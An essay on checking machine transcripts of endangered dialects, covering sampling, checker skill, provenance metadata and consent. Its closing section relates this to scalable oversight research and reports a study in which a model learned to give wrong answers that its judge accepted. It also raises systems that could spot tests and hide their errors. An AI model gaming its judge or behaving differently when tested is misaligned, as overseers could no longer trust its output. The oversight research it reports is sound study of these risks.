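A speaker can check for invented passages without writing down every word. She can listen to a segment, say in a sentence what it is about or that nobody is talking, and only then read the machine's text to see whether it matches. If each segment takes two minutes, 300 take ten hours. An archive could have the speaker check all 300 this way and transcribe only 50 in full.

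### Estimating what two checkers missed

When two people check the same transcripts separately, the overlap between their findings gives an idea of how many errors neither of them found. Suppose that one finds 30 errors and the other 24, and that 18 of these are the same. The first checker found 18 of the second's 24 errors, or 75%. If she finds 75% of all errors, her 30 imply a total of 40:

estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

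Together they found 36 different errors, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

The method works only if an error that one checker misses is no harder than average for the other to find, which is unlikely here. Suppose the transcripts also contain 20 dialect words that the recogniser replaced with similar standard words, and both checkers miss them. The true total is then 60, but the estimate is still 40. The 26.5% of substitutions that looked and sounded right are errors of this type, and two people reading the same draft will tend to miss the same ones. It helps if at least one checker works blind, and if the two differ in age or come from different villages. Even then, the archive should treat the estimate as a minimum.

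A more direct test is to plant known errors and count how many the checkers find. The easiest way is to take segments that a speaker has already transcribed blind and mix the recogniser's uncorrected drafts of them into a batch for correction. If the checkers find 10 of 20 known errors, the detection rate is about 50%, although with so few errors it could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The archive should tell the checkers beforehand that some segments are tests, or they may feel tricked.

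### Who is qualified to check

Someone who is skilled at transcribing the standard language may still transcribe a dialect poorly. Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (*Testifying While Black*, 2019) tested court reporters in Philadelphia, where many people speak African American English, on everyday sentences in that dialect. The reporters' certificates require 95% or 98% accuracy, but according to Vice, 27 reporters transcribed 83 sentences with an average accuracy of 82.9%. They often couldn't show that they had understood a sentence, and some of their errors changed who had done what.

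When fluent speakers are scarce, speakers of a related variety can check the sample instead. They know many of the words and can follow the gist, but the evidence suggests that they leave many errors uncorrected. In an experiment in *What shall we do with an hour of data?*, a trained linguist who knew Spanish and Catalan corrected machine drafts of Portuguese. The character error rate fell from 27% to 17%, so about one character in six was still wrong. Neighbouring dialects may be closer to each other than these languages are, but field tapes are harder to transcribe than the Portuguese clips, which were short and read aloud.

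A neighbour may also write down his own dialect instead of the speaker's. For the *Sprachatlas von Mittelfranken*, a dialect atlas of Middle Franconia, field workers visited 167 villages and transcribed people's answers on the spot in a very detailed phonetic script. Mathussek (2016), in *On the problem of field worker isoglosses*, used software to group the villages by how similar their transcribed words were. Several of the groups matched the areas that individual field workers had covered. When Mathussek checked a sample of the suspicious differences against the tapes, she couldn't hear most of them. The field workers' transcription habits had affected these groups more than the differences between the dialects had.

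One of them, Alfred Klepsch, spoke the Nuremberg dialect himself. For three years he nearly always wrote certain vowels as more open than they were. After a colleague pointed this out, he tried to correct for it and, according to the atlas, probably overcorrected in places.

Ordinary dialect spelling records far less detail, so these habits would do less damage in an archive's transcripts. But the atlas team's main precaution takes little effort and is worth copying. All the field workers transcribed the same interview, which then served as a common reference. An archive can ask every checker to transcribe the same five minutes, which a fluent speaker has already gone through carefully, and see which words and sounds each one gets wrong. It should also split each village's tapes among several checkers, because otherwise nobody can tell the village's dialect from the checker's habits.

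A speaker of a related dialect can still save a fluent speaker a lot of time by finding the invented and missing passages in the transcript, so that the fluent speaker only has to decide what the dialect words are. Harrington also recommends good headphones, regular breaks, a quiet room and repeated tests of skill, which are all easier to provide than another fluent speaker.

### Payment and authority

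Little has been published on what archives pay speakers for this work. Diarra and colleagues state that they paid their ten transcribers fairly, but give no rates. Their figures show why an archive shouldn't pay by the length of the recording. Professional transcription of English costs $90 to $180 per hour of audio in the United States. At those rates, someone who needs 36 hours to correct an hour of Bambara would earn $2.50 to $5 per hour of work.

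Paying per segment has a similar problem. The Bambara transcribers' average speeds ranged from 21 to 66 segments an hour, partly because some of them had power cuts and poor internet connections. A rate per segment also rewards people for accepting the draft unchanged. An hourly rate avoids both problems, and it should cover training, test segments and time spent discussing difficult words.

A fluent speaker doesn't necessarily have the right to hear every tape. Daul and colleagues note that the five women who recorded Yan-nhangu with Bowern were recognised by their community as having the authority to speak about the language. The agreements covering those recordings restrict how they can be used. A random sample could easily include a family quarrel or a ceremony that only certain people may hear.

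Before drawing the sample, the archive should ask whoever controls access to remove any tapes that the checkers are not allowed to hear. The error rate will then apply only to the remaining tapes. A machine transcript can help an authorised person decide what to listen to first, as with the Muruwari index that San and colleagues built. But the recogniser may have skipped a sentence that makes a tape private, so the authorised person should listen to the tape before opening it to others.

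Somebody also has to decide what counts as correct when speakers disagree. A fluent speaker from one town may reject a word that is normal in the next, as nearly happened with Charles Yarlott's word for "store" in Crow. The archive can ask the person on the tape, or a relative or neighbour, and otherwise record both opinions and who held them. An outside linguist can describe the disagreement but shouldn't settle it for the community.

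### When no speaker is left

Once nobody speaks the language, old transcripts are the best evidence for checking the recogniser's output. If a linguist made them with speakers before the archive had a recogniser, as Bowern did for Yan-nhangu, that output cannot have influenced them.

In three places, Bowern could not choose between the recogniser's word and her own, because the two sound nearly the same and both would make sense. She could have asked a speaker when she made the recordings, but now the most accurate transcript possible gives both readings.

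Without old transcripts, an archive has to rely on people with partial knowledge, such as descendants who remember some of the language, speakers of the nearest living dialect and linguists who have studied it. They should work blind too, and the archive should adjust its claims to what they can detect. If tests on a related dialect suggest that they would notice only one invented passage in five, finding none in 300 segments means that up to about 5% of segments could contain one, not the 1% that would apply if they noticed every one. For normalised words there may be no meaningful limit, since a person who never knew *lannert* won't notice that it has been replaced.

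Even if nobody knows what a word means, a phonetician may be able to rule out some readings by hearing, for example, that it has two syllables and ends in a *t*. If several people listen blind and can't agree on any reading, the transcript should have a timed gap. If the archive wants to keep the recogniser's output for that gap, it should store it in a separate field so that the next person can listen without reading it first.

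## Labelling, publishing and correcting machine transcripts

On an archive's website, a transcript by a fluent speaker and one by Whisper look the same. The archivist who ran the recogniser knows which is which, but people will still be reading the transcripts after she retires. The archive therefore has to label each transcript with the information later readers need to judge it.

### What to record

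In November 2025 Mia Ridge of the British Library asked colleagues on a mailing list whether any standard existed for recording the use of AI in transcripts and catalogue entries. *Documenting AI-created/enhanced records in catalogues/metadata/displays?* (Ridge, 2026) reprints her question and one reply, from a colleague who knew of no standard but suggested borrowing from a US federal guideline for caption files.

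That guideline, FADGI's *Guidelines for Embedding Metadata in WebVTT Files* (2024), puts the record inside the caption file, so the two are copied together. It strongly recommends seven fields: the type of text, its language, the responsible organisation, an identifier for the recording, the exact sound file, the creator of the captions and the date. None of them covers the model's version or human checks. An archive can add those in an optional field, but the guideline's example for that field, "[quality control] true", leaves out who checked what.

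The language field also can't distinguish dialects, because it takes a three-letter code for a whole language. A transcript with *lannert* and one with *lantern* would both be coded as English.

In July 2026, *Transcript Provenance Metadata Elements, version 1.0* (King, 2026) announced a more suitable set of fields, which librarians and archivists had drafted over 18 months specifically for transcripts and similar texts that often come from AI systems. An earlier call for comments, *Feedback requested* (King, 2025), says people would want to know which model made a Whisper transcript, with what parameter values, whether a person has corrected it and according to what conventions. For a dialect, the archive should also record how much of the transcript somebody checked and how well that person knows the dialect.

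The record should include the transcription settings because they change the text. OCUL (2026), a consortium of Ontario university libraries, found that the quality of its Whisper transcripts depended on adjusting the parameters by repeated experiment. In Easper, the user sets the number of speakers, the gap between segments and the minimum segment length. PARADISEC warns that segments that are too long can make the same word appear many times in the transcript.

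A simple label is better than nothing, but it can't describe a transcript made partly by software and partly by a person. Iowa State University Library's *Transcript—auto generated* (2025) defines a catalogue term that staff may not use with "human generated", so a machine draft that a person has corrected fits neither term well. The *Field guide* to APLS, a speech corpus, has a separate field for AI tools that assisted a human transcriber. It distinguishes software that divided the recording into turns from software that wrote the words.

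### A sample record

This record is for an invented tape, with one line of its transcript at the end.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recording | Tape 27, side A, 1974 |
| Sound file | T27A_access.mp3, a copy of T27A.wav |
| Kind of transcript | Dialect spelling, archive specification version 2 |
| Recogniser | Whisper large-v3, fine-tuned on six hours of the archive's transcripts (model 1.2) |
| Run | 3 March 2026, J. Hale |
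| Settings | Language: English. Lenient speech detector. Cuts at pauses over one second. Two speakers |
| Stretches without text | Nine minutes. J. Hale listened to all of them and heard speech at 21:07 |
| Human check | Ann Pell, a fluent speaker from the same village, transcribed 30 of 400 segments, chosen at random, without seeing the machine text |
| Result | No invented passages. 14 of 60 dialect words replaced with standard words |
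| Not checked | The other 370 segments |
| Permission | Speaker's daughter, 10 January 2026: transcription and search, but no use in training |
| Latest change | Version 1.1, 20 April 2026. Send corrections to the archive's tape desk |
| **Line 212** | 14:32.0 to 14:35.4 |
| Machine text | she hung the lantern by the door |
| Corrected text | she hung the lannert by the door (Ann Pell, 20 April 2026) |

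Readers can work out how little the check proves if the label gives the sample sizes, but not if it only says "checked". Finding no invented passages in 30 segments is still compatible with one segment in ten containing one. The recogniser replaced 23% of the dialect words in the sample, but the share for the whole tape could be anywhere from about 14% to 35%.

The timestamps in line 212 matter most because they let readers check the recording themselves. The Oral History Association's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI Transcription for Oral Historians* (2026) mentions software for this called OHMS, a free system that Douglas Boyd designed to synchronise text with online audio and video.

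### Keeping the layers apart

Line 212 keeps both versions of the sentence. PARADISEC does the same in Elan, a program that displays rows of text, called tiers, in time with the sound. In PARADISEC's example Bislama file, the top tier has the recogniser's transcript, the second has the corrected version and the third has a machine translation.

If an archive keeps the machine tier, anyone can count the corrector's changes and recover a spoken form that the corrector replaced out of habit. The archive should leave the corrected tier empty until somebody has worked on it. If software copies the machine text into it to save typing, unchecked lines will look as though a person approved them.

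PARADISEC's browser tool, Cockatiel, fetches a recording from an online archive and divides it at silences and by speaker. The user writes a transcript or summary, which goes to a workspace for approval before it enters the archive. In June 2026, PARADISEC expected to release the tool soon to logged-in users of its catalogue.

Approval should have at least two grades, such as "accepted as unchecked machine text" and "accepted after a check by a speaker", because the approver may not know the language. With only one grade, approval could make a bad transcript more convincing.

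Exporting can undo this work, because one of Cockatiel's five export formats, the .srt subtitle format, has no field for a record of this kind. The archive could put "machine" in the file name and a warning in the first caption, but anyone who copies a single sentence will lose both.

### Corrections after publication

Most errors will remain when the transcript goes online. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Statement on AAPB Content, Metadata and Transcripts* says that staff can't fully review each of the archive's more than 100,000 programmes. It warns that speech-to-text tools often make mistakes with regional or cultural accents and dialects, and gives an address for complaints. Volunteers also correct the archive's transcripts on the FixIt+ website, according to Nextgov's *How the Library of Congress is using both AI and volunteers* (2026).

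When anyone can correct transcripts of an endangered dialect, volunteers may replace dialect words with standard ones, such as *lannert* with *lantern*, because far more of them will know the standard language than the dialect. An archive can put suggested corrections on a separate tier, record each volunteer's name and knowledge of the dialect, and let a dialect speaker choose among the suggestions.

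Better recognisers will appear, and Ridge points out that a record of which recogniser and version produced a transcript shows where a new run might make a big difference. The new output should go in its own tier and should not overwrite lines that people have corrected. Each change to the transcript needs a new version number, so that someone who quoted version 1.0 can see that line 212 has changed.

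### Where an unmarked error goes

If the archive had published *lantern* with no label, someone searching the collection for lighting might cite the woman's sentence as evidence that her family owned a lantern. A dictionary maker counting words in the transcripts would find *lantern* but no *lannert*, and might conclude that the dialect had lost its own word for the net. A teacher could put the sentence in a reader for learners, who would repeat it to their children.

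Machine translation can hide the error further. PARADISEC's translation tool lets the user choose which tier to translate, and the archive's example used the corrected Bislama. If a user chose the uncorrected tier of another file, the tool might well produce fluent English about a lantern, and both transcription and translation would separate an English reader from the recording.

The error can also get into the material used to check later transcripts. If a glossary draws on unmarked machine transcripts, a later recogniser that wrongly writes *lantern* will match the glossary. If an archive scores a new recogniser against the old transcript, the recogniser will lose points for correctly writing *lannert*.

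### Training the next recogniser

Developers often build a smaller or cheaper recogniser by running Whisper over untranscribed audio, discarding the transcripts that look worst, and training a new model, the student, on the rest. Zolkepli argues that this filtering "deletes the evidence and keeps the behaviour". It removes the clips where Whisper wrote "thank you for watching" over music, and nobody puts them back with an empty transcript, so the student has almost no examples from which to learn when to write nothing.

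Most speech collections widen the gap because their makers trim the recordings to the parts that contain speech. Zolkepli found obvious failures in only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos trimmed this way. That is far below the rate for AudioSet's untrimmed clips.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on published descriptions of how developers build their training data, and Zolkepli did not test any of the student models. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a finding that one of them, Distil-Whisper, invents less text than Whisper on long recordings. Some developers also add clips without speech after filtering. A student can evidently improve on its teacher, so it seems safer to conclude that filtering alone doesn't train a model to output nothing when there is no speech than that every student fully inherits its teacher's tendency to invent text.

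Normalisation is a worse problem for an archive that trains on its own machine transcripts. A filter can find loops and requests to subscribe, but it will keep "she hung the lantern by the door". The next model is then trained on the wrong word as the correct answer.

Errors in machine transcripts can quickly outnumber correct human examples in training data. Suppose, as an invented example, that an archive has two hours of human transcripts, in which *lannert* occurs four times, and 200 hours of machine transcripts of similar speech. Speakers say the word 400 times on those tapes, and the recogniser has written *lantern* 380 times and *lannert* 20 times. If the archive trains on everything, 380 of the 404 examples of the word, or 94%, have the wrong label. It can leave out the machine text and train on the four correct human examples only if provenance records show which transcripts are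 which.

### Permission, and the right to refuse

The people Turner recorded in 1935 could not have agreed to speech recognition, and neither could most speakers on other old field tapes. Permission to keep a tape or play it to visitors doesn't settle whether the archive may run a recogniser over it, publish the text or use the recording for training. The archive needs to ask about each of these.

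Institutions differ on when using AI on archives requires consent. Australia's National Film and Sound Archive (NFSA, 2024) promises to declare its use of AI, to take particular care with First Nations collections and to seek consent "where required", but its principles don't define when consent is required. OpenBroadcaster's *AI Training Policy* is stricter. The organisation will not run AI on Indigenous archives without direct consent from the rightful knowledge keepers and governing bodies, so the rule covers transcription as well as training.

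The Endangered Languages Project, a website where people share materials about their languages, does not allow anyone to train AI models on what it hosts. Its *ELP Statement on Our Use of AI Tools* responds to articles, apparently written by AI, that falsely claimed the project was building language models from those materials. The project sometimes uses transcription tools for dominant languages, and a person always checks its machine translations. It supports communities' right to decide "whether, when, and how" they engage with language technology.

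Oral historians are still discussing privacy, informed consent and intellectual property in AI transcription. The Oral History Association announced an online session on these topics for 21 July 2026. The announcement gives dialects and older recordings as examples of difficult audio but sets no policy.

Archives should ask about training separately because it is hard to reverse. UVA Library's *Protecting what remains* describes a University of Virginia protocol that advises against letting companies train general-purpose models on archival material. The protocol generally permits search systems and internal models that the archive controls, and advises institutions to secure a "right to stop" before they sign anything. If a family withdraws a tape after the archive has fine-tuned an internal recogniser on it, deleting the transcript does not remove the tape's influence from the model. The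 archive would have to retrain without that tape, so it should keep a list of the recordings used to train each model.

Communities may also want no transcript. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) calls this "productive non-recognition" and gives cultural protocol, privacy and resistance to surveillance as reasons. It also argues that communities should keep the right to withdraw their recordings and to control how they are used later. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) warns that speech projects risk ignoring Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous people control Indigenous data.

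If a community refuses to have a tape transcribed, the archive should record this in its catalogue, or the next archivist may unknowingly run the whole shelf through a recogniser. The refusal binds only the archive, so it may have to keep the sound offline too. Ridge mentions a university librarian whose oral histories were behind a login, but whose users' browsers had begun offering to transcribe them. If a community agrees to transcription, the archivist can use Easper, which needs no internet connection, so the recording never has to leave their laptop.

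### A flawed transcript or an unsearchable tape

Leaving a tape untranscribed also has drawbacks. Without a transcript, people have nothing to correct, and a speaker's grandchildren may never find her voice among thousands of hours of audio. *Transcription of Audio and Video with OpenAI's Whisper* describes how Princeton Theological Seminary accepts imperfect transcripts because they make recordings searchable and help deaf users. However, the seminary's staff can read the language and review every transcript.

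How much a rough transcript helps with searching depends on how often a word occurs. Suppose a recogniser writes each dialect word correctly 40% of the time, independently of the other occurrences. For a word that speakers use five times, the chance that a search finds at least one of them is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

The chance of finding a word that someone says only once is 40%. A recogniser that doesn't know *lannert* may miss it every time, so a higher estimate for a repeated word is optimistic. A rough transcript is therefore better for finding a story about fishing than for finding a rare word.

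The archive can get much of this benefit without showing the text. Software searches the machine transcript, and the reader sees only a reference such as "Tape 27, 14:32" and a button to play the sound. Readers then can't quote the recogniser's sentence or copy it into a dictionary. But this doesn't help deaf users, and a search can still lead a stranger to a family quarrel that nobody would have found by listening. For tapes with sensitive material, a volunteer's summary of each part is safer, as long as the volunteer is allowed to hear them.

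If the people with authority over a tape agree, publishing a labelled search index seems better than leaving the tape unsearchable. The case for displaying the full text is weaker if nobody has checked a sample, and an archive shouldn't offer unchecked text to learners or dictionary makers. They are the readers most likely to pass on its mistakes, and many of them can't yet hear the difference between *lantern* and *lannert*.

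## What the case shows about overseeing models whose errors users cannot see

An archivist who publishes transcripts in a dialect she doesn't know relies on a model whose work she can't judge. AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, who described the problem as how to train models well with limited human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

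Transcription fits both definitions, depending on who supervises. Ikema speakers understand Ikema far better than any recogniser, but there are few of them, so the archive can get little of their time. The archivist doesn't know Ikema, so even a poor recogniser may transcribe it better than she can.

### Testing oversight while experts still exist

If a system were better than everyone at a task, nobody could grade an experiment in supervising it. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, suggested practising on tasks where a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts supervise the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. One of Cotra's examples was a translation model supervised by people who know only one of the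 two languages.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. Participants could question a chatbot that often made mistakes. The results come from four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who, working alone, did better than the model.

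| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. But their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy justified. The researchers saw participants accept plausible false claims because they knew too little to check them. On the story questions, participants could ask the model for a quotation and look for it in the text. An archivist has the recording, but she can't check a transcript against it this way if she doesn't understand the speech. The participants also learned the right answer after each question, which no archivist does.

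Later experiments gave the supervisor more help. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people, using little-known scientific and technological developments. They had about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser arguing for one answer left it at about 50%. When several judges voted, with confident votes weighted more heavily, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

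These gains are real, but random guessing would score 50%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, AI judges role-playing particular people reached 78.5% with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

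Debate would probably do little for a dialect transcript. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps a weak judge only if the critic knows more than the judge. Two models could argue over *lannert* and *lantern*, but if neither has learned the dialect, the judge is choosing between two guesses. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no known documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

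### Fluent output is no evidence of accuracy

Someone who trusts a transcript because it reads well is assuming that accurate lines are more likely to read well than inaccurate ones. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this:

odds that a fluent line is right = odds before reading it × (share of right lines that are fluent / share of wrong lines that are fluent)

If right and wrong lines are equally likely to be fluent, the reader learns nothing from a line's fluency. For a dialect, fluency can even be evidence of an error, because a faithful line contains words like *lannert* that look like mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of faithful lines and 95% of normalised ones read as good English. A line that had an even chance of being faithful then has only a 39% chance once the reader sees that it is fluent.

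The lesson is too strong for a reader who knows the transcript's language. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* found that about half of the wrong words made no sense in context, so in ordinary English a sentence that makes sense is somewhat more likely to be right.

Training can make other AI systems' errors harder to detect over time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The judge's approval kept rising, but after a while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted.

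The researchers then added a critic and rewarded it for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% from training on the true answers. But they had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it persuaded the judge almost every time, whether or not the answer was right.

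Nobody trained Whisper to win an archivist's approval, so this pressure is weaker in transcription. An archive can still create some if it tries five recognisers and keeps the one whose output reads best, which may well be the one that normalises the dialect most.

### A human check adds nothing when the human lacks the knowledge

A check is useful only if the checker accepts correct lines more often than incorrect ones, and for some errors that takes specialist knowledge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to compare emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, with the tables in company reports. Participants caught 82% of the figures with typing errors and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule, even though the rules were on the screen.

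For one table, the AI's figure was right, but recognising this required knowing about two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21% of people accepted the figure. A checker who lacks the relevant knowledge can therefore do damage by rejecting something correct, as when a volunteer "corrects" *lannert*.

Skill made a similar difference in programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used an AI agent to write short Python functions. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. By analogy, an archivist who has used Whisper for years still needs a neighbour who speaks the dialect to check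 the transcripts.

People who missed a defect were usually confident that the code met the requirements, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. People who fixed the defect were hardly more confident, so an archive can't tell a good check from a bad one by asking the checkers how sure they are.

People who know a subject well can still miss an AI's errors in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were significantly less likely to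 correct an unfairly harsh mark if they thought an AI had given it. A fluent speaker may defer to a recogniser in the same way, which is another reason to have her transcribe without seeing the recogniser's draft.

Governments still often rely on people to check algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and found little evidence that people can provide the oversight they require. People follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the output. Green concludes that such policies create a false sense of security and shift the blame for errors onto frontline staff.

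Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, where even an expert can only estimate. A fluent speaker with a clear recording is in a much better position to judge a transcript. Even an archivist who doesn't know the dialect can catch text that the model invented where the recording is silent.

### An indirect signal is worth only what it proved on similar cases

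A supervisor who can't judge the output directly has to use something that tends to correlate with accuracy, such as a confidence score. Somebody has to measure how strong that correlation is on cases with known answers, and the result may not hold for other kinds of cases.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, ran the experiment closest to the archivist's situation. They showed 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish 20 Spanish translations of English texts about COVID-19. Half the translations needed review by someone who knew both languages. Participants decided which were safe to share, first unaided and then with one of four aids:

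| Aid | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Highlights on suspected errors in the Spanish | 64.7% |
| A language model's comments on the translation | 69.3% |
| The Spanish translated back into English | 71.6% |
| Questions answered from both the original and the back-translation | 76.5% |

In Ki and colleagues' study, highlights were the only aid that didn't significantly improve decisions, though they might seem the most direct help. Kuhn and colleagues had a similar result when they highlighted words in transcripts. Ki and colleagues could rank the aids only because five bilingual people had already judged the translations. Overall, participants were worse at recognising bad translations, which supervisors mainly need to catch, than good ones.

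The two most successful aids worked because participants could read the original and compare it with another English text. An archivist who has a machine transcript translated into English can read the translation but can't check it against the original, because she can't follow the speech. The best aid in this experiment would therefore be almost useless to her. The errors in the translations were also artificial, so the aids may do worse on a translation system's own mistakes.

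*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets a similar condition for training AI systems to do research that people find hard to judge. The qualities that training rewards must stay closely tied to the real goal once the system is in use, and it is unclear whether existing oversight methods achieve this for such research. An archive has an easier task if it holds old transcripts of similar tapes to test against.

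Green would require a government agency to show that its human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review. An archive could apply the same rule on a small scale by publishing how many of the known errors in a test its checkers found before it describes any transcript as checked.

Sandwiching has this limitation too, because researchers can test a method only on tasks that have experts but want to use it on tasks that have none. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who ask a model for software they couldn't check themselves. A method that works for software will still need a separate test on dialect recordings.

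### Correcting the visible errors can raise trust while the invisible ones remain

Suppose a transcript has 100 errors. Sixty are obvious, such as loops and requests to subscribe, and 40 are like *lantern*. A careful archivist removes the 60. The transcript is now much better, but she and most of her readers can't see any of the errors that remain. Because readers no longer come across obvious mistakes, they have less reason to doubt the rest. Filtering machine transcripts before training a new recogniser has the same effect on the training data.

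This argument assumes that people read more carefully after they have noticed an error, and the evidence for that is mixed. In some of the tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set, the agent's code visibly failed a test. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The visible failure seems to have made them more alert, but only briefly. However, those 11 tasks came from six people, and over the whole experiment participants caught about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure.

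Beck and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. They gave some people three wrong suggestions at the start and others three right ones, and this made no meaningful difference to how well they judged the next seven. This lesson therefore has the weakest experimental support of the four, but an archive can act on it with little effort. A note such as "60 obvious errors removed, dialect words not checked" restores the warning that readers lost when those errors were corrected.

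### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

A speech recogniser is much easier to oversee than a system that might try to deceive people, because it transcribes a segment the same way whether or not a speaker is going to check it. A random sample is therefore a fair guide to the rest of the collection. If a system could detect when it was being tested and hid its errors, it might do well on the sample and badly elsewhere. Archives do not need the "control" methods that researchers are developing to withstand models that deliberately subvert their supervision.

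But errors can be hard to see even when nothing intends to hide them. A decoder outputs *lantern* because the word is likely, and a reader accepts it for the same reason. The comparison holds in this respect, because Kenton and colleagues' model could also mislead its judge without planning to, since training rewarded whatever the judge approved.

Another objection is that the recording survives, so people can correct the transcript later. This is a large advantage over many other uses of AI. If an agent deletes a file or sends a payment, a perfect record of what it did may not undo the harm. A strategic recommendation may have no fixed fact to check it against. But the advantage shrinks as the number of speakers falls. Once nobody understands the dialect, the archive can't use the recording to correct the transcript, even though the right words are still on it. The log of an AI system's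 actions has the same weakness if it is too long or too technical for anyone to follow.

Most endangered dialects have some experts, but too few, and an archive can make good use of their time with random samples and blind transcription. The same approach should work for AI-written code, which skilled programmers can judge but have no time to read in full. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no literature on extending human oversight to such large volumes of output, so the archives' methods may be of some use there. They won't help where a system is better than every available expert, for which the nearest equivalent in an archive is a language with no speakers left.

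The strongest objection is that better models may shrink the problem, even if checkers become less careful. Some carelessness is likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. But suppose a recogniser gets 1,000 of 10,000 lines wrong and checkers catch 60% of the errors, which leaves 400. If a new model gets only 200 lines wrong, the archive ends up with fewer errors even if the checkers catch none of them.

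For a dialect, it matters which 200 errors remain. They will probably affect many of the rare words that matter most to a dictionary maker, and for some languages nobody can record more examples to train on.

With general AI systems, the objection is weaker for a different reason. People give a more capable general system harder work, which is also harder to check, while a better recogniser still has the same tapes to transcribe. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study of oversight in four games, including debates and a search for hidden flaws in code. With every method tested, the supervisors succeeded less often as the system they oversaw became stronger.
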